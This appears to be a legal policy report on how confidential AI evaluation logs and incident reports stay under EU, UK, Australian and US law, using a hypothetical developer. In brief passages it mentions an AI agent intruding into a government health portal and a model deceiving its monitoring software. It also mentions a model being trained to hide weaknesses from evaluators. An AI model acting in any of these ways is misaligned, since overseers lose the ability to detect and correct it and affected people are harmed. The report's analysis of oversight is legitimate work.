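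**Paragraph 2** allows the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. The Office could therefore ask for the log of the June test but would struggle to justify asking for all of Larch's logs. A competition law ruling suggests that judges may still allow large requests. The Commission had ordered Facebook to produce every document containing certain search terms, and in 2023 the EU's General Court rejected the company's complaint that this covered too much irrelevant material. Facebook did win a requirement that Commission staff examine documents with sensitive personal data in a virtual data room, with the company's lawyers present. The word "strictly" gives Larch a somewhat better argument than Facebook had.

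The same paragraph, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the authorities to have adequate and effective cybersecurity and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion could take years, because the Commission has five years to fine a developer and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If Larch broke the rules in June 2026, the Office could argue that it needs the log until 2036.

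**Paragraph 3** mainly concerns AI systems used by police, border and asylum authorities. It restricts disclosure of information that national authorities exchange in confidence about those systems, so it would seldom affect a developer's test logs.

Under **paragraph 4**, confidentiality does not prevent warnings, so the Office may tell the company that sells the file-sharing program about the flaw. The paragraph also preserves the authorities' other rights and duties to exchange information, and duties to provide information under the criminal law of EU member states, according to the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. A prosecutor in a member state might therefore obtain the log.

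**Paragraph 5** lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an agreement with that country guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. It does not require them to ask or tell Larch first. A foreign court could bypass this process by ordering Larch to hand over its own copy.

### Testing the model, and the experts who help

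The Office's own tests create further safety data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets the rules for these tests. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. Access can extend beyond questioning the model through an API (a connection between computer programs) to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the machines that run it. It can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

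The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise Larch could see which weaknesses the Office was looking for and train its model to hide them. But companies also use access logs to detect intruders, so without them Larch might not notice if someone stole an evaluator's password and used it. The Office might also have the only log of the evaluation.

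The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these tests. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because the most experienced evaluators tend to have gained their experience working for developers. The Commission must also assess the expert's security arrangements. The expert must promise confidentiality and is also bound by Article 78's duties on security and deletion. Larch could object that an expert lacked the required independence or skill, but it could not veto the appointment.

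A separate scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office, and it can ask the Office to obtain information from a developer. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) make this fairly hard to do:

- The panel member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, needs the backing of at least a third of the panel.
- The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than the task needs.
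- The Office then has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account.
- Only the rapporteur and the colleagues assigned to the same task, normally two, may see the answer, through secure means and for a limited time.
- Before they see it, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how the group will keep it confidential. The Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

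These controls are tighter than the one-off contracts that private evaluators usually rely on. However, the regulation does not forbid the three experts from keeping a copy, and up to a fifth of the panel can be nationals of countries outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The safeguards also cover only information that the panel asked for. If the Office obtains an answer on its own initiative and consults a panel member about it, the member's general duty of confidentiality applies instead. Dismissal is the only penalty that the regulation names for breaching that duty.

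### When a company faces a fine

A company that faces a fine has a right to know the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may belong to other companies. Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against Larch's rival Alder, whose model also failed Tern's test, and puts Larch's log in the file for comparison.

The Commission can ask Larch to mark the parts it considers confidential, give reasons for each, and supply a redacted version with a short description of everything it has blacked out. The Commission may treat anything Larch fails to mark or justify as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must tell Larch that it intends to disclose the passage and give it a week to object. If Larch objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but it must then wait at least another week before disclosing the passage, which gives Larch just enough time to ask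 the EU courts to intervene.

Alder sees nothing until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with the confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get all the documents on the file, unredacted. They must first accept "terms of disclosure", which forbid them to tell Alder what they read or to use it outside the case and related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission needs their names in advance and can make them read the most sensitive papers on its own premises. If one of them takes a job with Alder or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, the Commission must be told.

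Larch's working attack and private instructions could therefore reach people its rival pays. The Commission can still withhold a document from these people or redact parts of it, but only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to Larch outweighs Alder's need to see the whole document. It can also replace the full procedure with access to redacted versions if that procedure would cause disproportionate delay or work. The exception for exceptional circumstances seems to suit a working attack on software that people still use, but not the model's score, which Alder's experts may need to argue that Alder did no worse than others. Alder cannot see the internal papers of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities unless the Commission needs them to prove its case.

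If the Commission opened proceedings against Larch instead, the engineer's note would cause more trouble than the trade secrets. Since the 1989 *Orkem* judgment, companies in EU competition cases have been able to refuse questions that would force them to admit an infringement, but they must hand over existing documents, however damaging. Those would include the engineer's note, which says "Same as March, still not fixed". EU privilege is also narrower than American privilege. In competition cases it covers advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, so the memorandum from Larch's California lawyers might not qualify. The AI Act has no privilege rule, and the Commission would probably follow the competition cases.

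The procedure for marking and redacting documents covers only material that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened. As long as it has opened none against OpenAI or Anthropic, the main protections for their answers are Article 78 and the EU treaties' general rule that officials must keep professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs.

### When a member of the public asks

A journalist in Berlin can ask the Commission for Larch's log under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-access law, without giving a reason. The law covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. If it releases the log, no restrictions like the terms of disclosure apply, and Alder can read it too.

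Article 78 alone probably does not allow the Commission to refuse a public request for these documents, because it requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the EU's public-access law. The Commission would have to find an exemption in that law. If the exemption protects commercial interests or investigations, the Commission must still release the document when the public interest in disclosure is stronger. The exemptions for public security and privacy apply without that weighing. The Commission must also release any part of a document that no exemption covers. The likely results for Larch's log are as follows.

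| Part of the log | Likely exemption | Does the public interest count? | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private instructions to the model | Commercial interests | Yes | Withheld, at least while Larch uses them |
| The model's score | Commercial interests | Yes | Uncertain; harder to withhold if Larch publishes similar scores |
| The flaw and the working attack | Public security | No | Withheld until the flaw is repaired, perhaps longer |
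| Two names and email addresses | Privacy | No, though the journalist could try to show a need for them | Blacked out |
| "Same as March, still not fixed" | An investigation, if one is under way; otherwise commercial interests | Yes | Hard to withhold once any investigation is over |

The Commission can sometimes avoid this line-by-line work. EnBW, a German energy company, asked for the Commission's file on a cartel that it believed had overcharged it for electrical equipment. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission could presume that releasing any document in such a file would harm the investigation and the companies' commercial interests. EnBW had to show that the presumption was wrong or that a stronger public interest required disclosure. The Court relied partly on the special rules for access to cartel files, which people could bypass if they could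 get the same papers through a public request.

In medicines law, by contrast, the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the European Medicines Agency did not have to presume that a clinical study report was confidential. PTC Therapeutics, an American drug company, had submitted the report to get a medicine approved. When the agency decided to release most of it, PTC argued that the whole report was presumptively confidential. The court also ruled that PTC had failed to show specifically how disclosure would harm it.

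Once proceedings open against a developer, the Commission's file will look much like a cartel file, with similar limits on who may see it and how they may use it. The *EnBW* presumption would probably apply. A routine incident report is closer to PTC's study, because the law requires this safety information from everyone who sells this type of product. Larch should therefore expect weaker protection for a routine report than for evidence in a case against it. The Commission must consult Larch before releasing the log unless it is clear whether the log should be released, and Larch can go to court to stop the release, as PTC tried to do.

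### Trade secrets and leaks

The AI Act requires the Office to protect trade secrets after it receives them, so Larch can't cite the trade secrets in its log as a reason to withhold it. Critics of confidentiality rules fear that companies will call anything embarrassing a trade secret, but doing so wouldn't keep a document from the Office.

The criticism applies more strongly to those who might check the Office's work. The Office must consider trade secrets before it asks a developer for information on the scientific panel's behalf, and it does not publish the panel's opinions where they would reveal trade secrets or confidential business information. If the Office read Larch's log and mistakenly concluded that nothing was wrong, few outsiders could correct it. A company also risks little by claiming too much as confidential, since the Commission usually does no more than reject a bad claim.

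A court could limit such claims by asking what the secrecy protects. Larch's instructions have commercial value because rivals don't know them, whereas keeping the engineer's note secret mostly spares Larch embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. In *Bank Austria* (2006), the General Court held that a company fined for breaking competition law has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details of what it did. The same reasoning would allow the Commission to quote the note in a published decision against Larch. That reasoning would help less in cases that end without a fine, though the public may have good reason to examine those too.

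Developers have reason to worry about leaks from regulators. In late 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and stole confidential documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said the thieves had altered part of the correspondence before publishing it. A stolen evaluation log could do more direct damage if it contained a working attack. This is a good reason to let officials read the most dangerous passages on Larch's own machines, but a poor reason to hide the rest from them. However, the current rules normally require companies to send documents to the Commission digitally, which leaves it with a copy.

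Article 78 sets no penalty for officials who break it, but a company or person harmed by a breach can sue the EU for damages. The best-known claimant is Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 1973 he secretly gave the Commission evidence of Roche's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped it identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him for economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice found that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality, but ordered it to pay only half of his losses because he was partly to blame for being identified.

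## Can a foreign authority get round a regulator's confidentiality?

Article 78 binds the European Commission and the people who help it apply the AI Act, but not a committee of the US Congress or an American prosecutor. Neither has to approach the Commission to see what a developer has told it, because the developer keeps a copy of what it sent and received, and the company that rents storage to the Commission holds whatever the Commission files there. A congressional committee has already obtained a confidential Commission document from a company that had received it, and published it. A foreign government could also legally demand files from the storage company, but there is no publicly known case of one doing this to get an EU institution's data.

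### The company's copy

On February 26, 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X Corp (Reuters, *US House panel subpoenas tech giants over foreign communications*). Jordan wanted their communications with foreign governments because he suspected those governments of making American companies restrict lawful speech. He was mainly concerned about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

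The House Judiciary Committee (2025) had subpoenaed nine companies by July 2025, when it published an interim report based on their documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), a press release from March, lists ten subpoenaed companies, including OpenAI. By then the companies had produced thousands of internal documents and messages. Jordan, the committee's chairman, reminded them that the subpoenas were "continuing in nature", so they had to keep and hand over new correspondence as well. The House Judiciary Committee (2026) addressed TikTok's reminder to the company's "Custodian of Records".

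A company has few ways to resist such a subpoena. If it refuses, it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. It can't easily get a judge to cancel the subpoena first, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland* (1975) that courts may not block a committee's subpoena if the inquiry is part of Congress's legitimate legislative work. Congress doesn't have to accept a foreign confidentiality rule as an excuse, or keep the documents secret once it has them. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so these will expire on January 3, 2027, though the new House could issue them again.

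The clearest case of a confidential document reaching the public this way is the decision in which the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The front page of *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) is marked "SENSITIVE", with instructions to share the document only with people who need to know, encrypt it and shred unwanted copies. The committee said it obtained the decision after issuing a subpoena, according to *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the committee posted the decision online on January 28, 2026, and describes the copy as inconsistently redacted. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, had asked the Commission for the same document three weeks earlier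 and was still waiting.

The Commission eventually publishes such decisions with confidential passages removed. It released this one in May 2026, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). The committee therefore took away the Commission's control over the timing and the redactions, which is less serious than exposing a document meant to stay secret for good. The Commission presumes that evidence from its investigations should stay unpublished, according to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). The committee still revealed a good deal about this investigation, because the decision runs to more than 180 pages and sets out when the Commission asked X for information, how X replied and what X argued in its defence.

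The committee may not have needed to put much pressure on X. The company was in dispute with the Commission, and its owner, Elon Musk, had threatened a response to the fine. A Commission spokesman declined to comment on "a company's decision to publish our decision that concerns them". In a March press release, Jordan described the subpoenas as necessary to let companies disclose documents without interference by foreign governments. A subpoena gives legal cover to a company that wants to disclose. A regulator can't rely on a company to resist when the two are already in conflict.

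The published documents also named officials. MLex's *European Commission considers privacy complaint against US House anti-DSA report* (2026) describes several unredacted documents in one of the committee's reports that revealed confidential data. Commissioner Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament on May 20 that the Commission was considering a complaint to a data protection authority on behalf of its staff, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission considers possible complaint regarding disclosure of its staff's personal data*. The complaint would concern the companies' liability under the GDPR. A claim against the committee's members would probably fail, since the US Constitution protects them from lawsuits over their legislative work. Gript, an Irish news site that sides with the committee, reported speculation that the case would go to Ireland's regulator, because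 most of the companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

Even a successful complaint would protect only personal data, so it would do nothing for the working attack in Larch's log.

The published documents concern online speech, and none is known to be an incident report or an evaluation log. OpenAI's presence on the list still matters because the subpoenas cover communications with "foreign censors", a term the committee applies to the whole Commission, which includes the AI Office. OpenAI could argue that its answers about runaway agents have nothing to do with censorship. The committee could remove that argument by issuing a new subpoena that explicitly covers those answers.

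Congress could demand the log from Larch even if Larch had never sent it to Brussels. A subpoena for Larch's correspondence with the Office would also reveal which passages interested the Office, what it suspected and which weaknesses it planned to test next.

Officials have reacted by leaving fewer records. Jordan's press release cites reporting that Prabhat Agarwal, who leads enforcement of the Digital Services Act, told other European regulators that his colleagues had moved some conversations from email to an encrypted app with messages that delete themselves. The House Judiciary Committee replied that its subpoenas cover those messages too. The committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) presents the committee's work as exposing secret dealings, but if Agarwal's account is right, the subpoenas have also made those dealings harder to document. That would hurt European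 courts and journalists as much as Congress. In an AI case, it could also leave the Office without a written record of a warning it gave or received.

### The regulator's own supplier

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet received Jordan's subpoenas because they correspond with regulators, but they also store governments' files. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary hearing, puts the three companies' combined share of the European cloud market at 70 percent.

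The Commission uses Microsoft 365, which includes email, documents and video calls. If an official at the AI Office emails a colleague a summary of Larch's log, Microsoft's systems hold the summary, even if the log itself is stored elsewhere. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021. In March 2024 the EDPS (2024) found that the Commission had broken the data protection rules for EU institutions in several ways, including by failing to ensure that Microsoft would not make disclosures that EU law forbids.

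The EDPS considered foreign access foreseeable even for data that never left the European Economic Area, because laws such as the CLOUD Act apply abroad. Microsoft had promised in the contract not to make unlawful disclosures, but that could not stop a foreign authority, which was not a party to the contract, from issuing an order. The Commission therefore needed technical measures that would leave Microsoft unable to comply, and the EDPS found that it did not have them. Microsoft kept access to the encryption keys and could read the data while processing it. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox feature controls access to a customer's data, but Microsoft had not designed it to block access resulting from a foreign government's order. The Commission used additional encryption for some sensitive documents, and the EDPS took no view on whether that worked.

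The EDPS ordered the Commission to comply by December 9, 2024. The Commission negotiated new terms with Microsoft, and the EDPS closed the case on July 11, 2025. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, found that the Commission now complied with the rules it had broken. For personal data processed inside the European Economic Area, the new contract allows Microsoft to disclose data only if EU or national law requires it. Only those laws can stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request. Microsoft had also moved more of its staff and data centres for the service into the EU, which reduces the amount of data sent abroad.

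The weakness of this outcome is that the new limits on disclosure are contract terms, and the same office had explained sixteen months earlier why contract terms could not bind foreign authorities. Wiewiórowski's letter describes the new terms as complementing the existing technical measures, which the 2024 decision had judged ineffective against foreign orders. It does not mention the encryption keys. Under the new terms, the Commission would usually be warned before a disclosure and would have a claim against Microsoft after an unlawful one, but an American judge could still order disclosure. EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) adds that closing the case did not confirm the Commission's compliance with rules outside the investigation.

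The case also mainly concerned personal data, and Larch's log contains very little of that. In December 2023, the Commission and Microsoft signed an amendment that extends the limits on disclosure to the Commission's other confidential information, which would include an evaluation log.

### Exposure and access

Microsoft has publicly acknowledged the legal risk. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement, and he said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data from UGAP, the central purchasing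 body for schools and town halls. A later Sénat report drew on the inquiry when it described foreign cloud companies as a risk to the sovereignty of the data they host.

Carniaux conceded only that a valid order could oblige Microsoft to comply, and he said that this had not affected any European company in recent years. Many people nevertheless took his answer as an admission that the American government was reading French files.

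Microsoft has made stronger denials elsewhere. It told the EDPS that it had never provided EU public-sector customers' data to any government. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale under oath on May 13, 2026, that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities.

These denials deserve some weight, especially the sworn one, and no published case contradicts them, but they are weaker than they sound. Microsoft noted in a footnote to its statement to the EDPS that American law restricts what providers may confirm or deny about the demands they receive. A company that had received a secret intelligence order might not be allowed to disclose it, and the president of its French subsidiary might not know about it. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminal warrants, which often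 become public eventually, than about surveillance under Section 702.

American prosecutors would usually go to Larch for its log, but an intelligence agency might prefer the host, because the host's customer would probably never find out. The agency would also be more interested in the Office's internal assessment of the log, which Larch does not have.

A regulator that depends on a foreign host also risks losing access to its own files. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court.

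The Commission has since changed how it buys cloud services. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for judging bids in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework scores each bidder on eight objectives. Law and jurisdiction, which includes the bidder's exposure to foreign laws that apply abroad, counts for 10 percent of the score, and the supply chain counts for 20 percent. A bidder must also reach a minimum level on each objective. This matters more than the weights, because a company with serious exposure to American law could otherwise make up the lost points on other objectives. The minimum has to be high to have much effect, though, because the middle level on the framework's scale still allows substantial dependence on suppliers outside the EU.

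France has a stricter model in SecNumCloud, a security certificate for cloud services that hold sensitive data. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the Assemblée that Google could not obtain the certificate because of its American nationality and ownership. Google instead supplies its technology to S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, and has a non-voting observer on S3NS's board. Microsoft supplies Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up, and says it has no stake in the company or control over its operations.

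If only the French operator can open the files, an American order to Google or Microsoft should produce nothing. But the operator would still depend on American software and its updates. It could also receive foreign orders directly if its group did business abroad, as happened to OVHcloud in Canada.

### What "inviolable" covers

A protocol attached to the EU treaties gives the Commission a protection that Larch and Tern lack. It provides that "the archives of the Union shall be inviolable", which means that police and courts in the member states may not search or seize the EU's files without the EU's consent or permission from its Court of Justice.

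The Court decided how far this protection extends in a case against Slovenia. In July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank while investigating officials over a 2013 bank rescue. They took electronic documents from the governor's computer as well as paper files. Some of the documents concerned the work of the European Central Bank (ECB), which protested. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Slovenia had broken the protocol by seizing those documents without the ECB's agreement. It defined the EU's archives as all documents, of any type and in any medium, that EU bodies or their staff create or receive in the course of their work and that relate to that work. The documents did not have to be on EU premises.

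That definition fits the copy of Larch's log in Frankfurt. The Office received the log in the course of its work, and the Court's test does not depend on who owns the building or the server. German police would therefore probably need the Commission's consent, or the Court's permission, before taking the file from the host. The Court has not ruled on a commercial cloud, though, and it could treat a host differently from a national central bank. A central bank belongs to the same European system as the ECB, and its governor sits on the ECB's governing council, whereas a cloud host is an ordinary supplier. But a host has even less claim to the contents than a central bank does, and the protection would mean little if an institution lost it by renting storage.

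Inviolability stops others from taking documents, but it does not entitle the Commission to refuse every request. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing industry asked for the Commission's inspection reports. The Court ordered the Commission to hand them over unless it could show compelling reasons for refusing.

The protection also does not cover documents that a company holds. Larch's original log was never part of the EU's archives, and a letter that the Office sends to Larch belongs to Larch. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar approach to the papers of the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation. Papers lost their protection if officials who had the authority to share them had given them to outsiders. The committee in Washington could therefore obtain the Commission's letters from companies without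 seeking access to the EU's archives.

The protocol's biggest limit is that it binds the 27 member states but not the US. American law gives the EU's delegation in Washington the immunities of an embassy, but it does not clearly protect the Commission's files in Brussels, let alone copies on a company's servers. The EDPS explained in the 2024 decision that an international immunity helps against a foreign government only if that country has accepted the immunity in its own law and its authorities are bound by it in practice.

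The Commission could instead argue that a demand to its host is an indirect demand against a foreign public body, but American precedent isn't encouraging. In 2014 the Supreme Court let a creditor of Argentina subpoena two banks for information about the country's assets around the world, holding that American sovereign immunity law did not shield Argentina from such requests. The Court left judges free to consider comity, and the comity argument is stronger for a regulator's confidential file on an AI company than for a debtor's bank records. But an American judge would decide whether to accept it, and the Commission might learn of the order only after the host had complied.

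### When a government keeps the data at home

Foreign authorities can also receive too little information. A developer's home government may want to keep advanced models and the details of their weaknesses inside the country, which puts it at odds with overseers abroad.

The UK AI Security Institute is particularly exposed to this because it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or a log. It relies on voluntary access, which has varied. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models. The following April, Politico reported that among the major developers only Google DeepMind had allowed anything like pre-release access. Later in 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

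Since access is voluntary, the American government would not need a law to interrupt it. An official could ask Larch to let American testers go first, or to withhold the results from Britain until the Americans had finished. Larch would have good commercial reasons to agree, and the institute could not appeal to anyone. Britain's leverage is that the institute has skilled testers and developers want its findings. For example, it spotted one of OpenAI's episodes before OpenAI did.

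The AI Office can fine a company that refuses it access, so an American restriction on that access would put Larch in the same position as OVHcloud. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It treated Britain, Belgium and 16 other places as close partners, but not Poland or Portugal. If Larch's model had been advanced enough, Larch would have needed an American licence to send its weights to an evaluator in Warsaw, even one the Commission had appointed. The department announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule. A similar rule in the future would conflict with the Commission's power to demand access to weights. Larch could reduce the conflict by letting the evaluator query the model through an API, since the weights would then stay in California.

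### How Britain keeps what it receives

The institute is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Parliament left another public research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, outside the Act in 2022, but has not done the same for the institute. Anyone in the world can ask the institute for documents, and it normally has 20 working days to answer.

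Suppose Larch lets the institute test its model. One exemption covers information that an authority obtains from someone else, if publishing it would let that person sue successfully for breach of confidence. Larch's private instructions would probably qualify. This exemption is nominally absolute, but the public interest still matters, because a claim for breach of confidence can fail if the public had a good enough reason to know.

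The exemption is a poor fit for documents that the institute writes itself, such as its test questions, its scores and its opinion of Larch's safeguards, because they did not come from Larch. To withhold them, the institute would have to rely on exemptions for commercial interests or national security, and both require it to weigh the public interest in disclosure. The working attack would almost certainly stay secret. A bare score for a model already on sale would be harder to withhold, unless it showed how useful the model was to an attacker.

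The strongest protection, which has little to do with Larch's interests, covers information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This information is exempt whatever the public interest. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so a report it helped to write could be much better protected than one the institute wrote alone. Another exemption covers confidential information from a foreign government, such as results that American testers share, but the institute must weigh the public interest before relying on this exemption.

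In 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its testing methods confidential and publish only some of its results. A private litigant in California would struggle to get the unpublished material from a British government department, which can claim immunity as part of a foreign state. The litigant would do better to subpoena Larch for the report it received from the institute.

### Australia's inquiry into OpenAI

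Australia has the opposite problem from the Commission. Its parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI wants to know what an OpenAI agent did in the Medicare portal on June 18, but the fullest record is an agent log that belongs to an American company.

Australian agencies presumably have their own records, since a portal's server normally logs the requests it receives, so they can partly check OpenAI's assurance about patient records. Those records can't show what OpenAI had told the agent to do, how the agent reasoned, or where else it went, and nobody discovered the intrusion from them before OpenAI wrote. The inquiry therefore depends on OpenAI both to report the event and to choose the evidence that explains it. This is a weak position even if OpenAI is honest, because a committee can't ask for a log it doesn't know exists.

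The inquiry's formal powers are of little help. An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and documents, but it cannot enforce a summons against someone in California, and either house can fine a company at most A$25,000 for contempt. Jason Kwon's evidence to the inquiry was useful, but OpenAI could have declined to give it without much legal risk. Australia can't use its CLOUD Act agreement with the US to target an American company, so even in a criminal investigation the police would have to use the slower treaty procedure.

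The subpoenas from Jordan's committee cover companies' communications with other countries as well as with the EU, so the committee may be able to obtain OpenAI's letters to the Australian government. Australia, by contrast, cannot compel OpenAI to produce its logs.

Australia could pass a law that requires companies to report and to keep the relevant logs. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome compulsory reporting. To enforce the law against a company whose staff and records are abroad, Australia would need leverage, such as government contracts or access to Australian customers.

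The inquiry can offer companies limited confidentiality in return for better evidence. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a committee can treat a document a company has prepared for it as private evidence, and Australian courts may not then order anyone to produce that document. The Act does not bind an American court, which could still order OpenAI to produce the original log and its own copy of what it sent to Australia.

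## How confidential are incident reports under American law?

American law protects incident reports much better against journalists than against litigants or investigators. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and all three exempt the reports from public-records requests. None of these laws prevents a court or a federal agency from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded records of safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two weeks after California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

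### What the states collect

The state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, these developers must report any "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
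- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

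Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Larch's June test wouldn't qualify either, because the model did what the test asked and harmed nobody. But suppose one of Larch's models, while doing routine work for Larch's engineers in 2027, deceives its monitoring software, and Larch decides it must report this. The report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but Larch keeps the logs.

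The states set different deadlines for incident reports and different rules on where officials may send them. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) has the loosest rules on sharing reports, while Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows California's rules.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis as New York |
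| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Where officials may send it | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | The same recipients as in California |
| Must they consider security and trade secrets first? | Yes | No, but they may | Yes |

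Before California officials pass on a report, they "shall strongly consider any risks related to trade secrets", public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. They can still send the report after considering these risks. The section doesn't require them to get a promise of confidentiality from the recipient. It also doesn't require them to warn Larch and let it object, as the European Commission must before it shows a disputed passage to a rival.

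California and Illinois don't list any foreign recipient. New York's "other governmental entities" could include the European AI Office, because the wording isn't limited to American bodies. A federal agency could also send a California report abroad, since SB 53 does not restrict what federal agencies do with the reports they receive.

Each state's exemption covers reports that developers submit to the designated state offices and the summaries that large developers must send, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The exemptions don't expressly cover a report that goes only to the police, so the police would have to rely on their own exemptions to withhold it.

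A transfer can also change which public-records law applies. SB 53 exempts reports from the California Public Records Act, but requests to the state legislature, which is allowed to receive the reports, fall under a separate law with its own exemptions. New York exempts a report from its public-records law even after a transfer, but a federal agency that receives the report follows federal law instead.

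California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting January 1, 2027, and to send it to the legislature. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train models of this size, and a reader who follows the news may recognise an unusual incident even if the developer isn't named.

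### Why an exemption is not a privilege

A public-records exemption lets an agency refuse requests from the public, but it doesn't affect a litigant's right to demand evidence. A California appeal court held in *Marylander* (2000) that the exemptions in the state's Public Records Act do not make a document privileged in a lawsuit. Federal courts treat the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act the same way.

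The newer AI laws keep this distinction. The RAISE Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), and the Illinois law contains the same words. Neither law lets private individuals sue a developer simply for breaking it, but someone harmed by Larch's model can still sue for negligence and ask for the incident report as evidence.

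In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ordered a company to give the FTC its file copies of confidential reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. The Court reasoned that the confidentiality rule restricted the government's use of the reports, not the copies in the company's files. Congress responded the next year by protecting those copies from legal process. The confidentiality provisions of the three state AI laws protect reports held by officials but don't similarly protect the developer's copy. A state rule protecting that copy generally wouldn't bind a federal agency enforcing federal law.

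The four likeliest readers of Larch's 2027 report would fare as follows.

| Who wants the report? | Could they get it from the state? | Could they get it from Larch? |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist | No, because all three states exempt it | Only if Larch agrees |
| Someone suing Larch | Perhaps, but the state can ask the judge to protect information it received in confidence | Yes, if the report is relevant, though the judge may limit who sees it |
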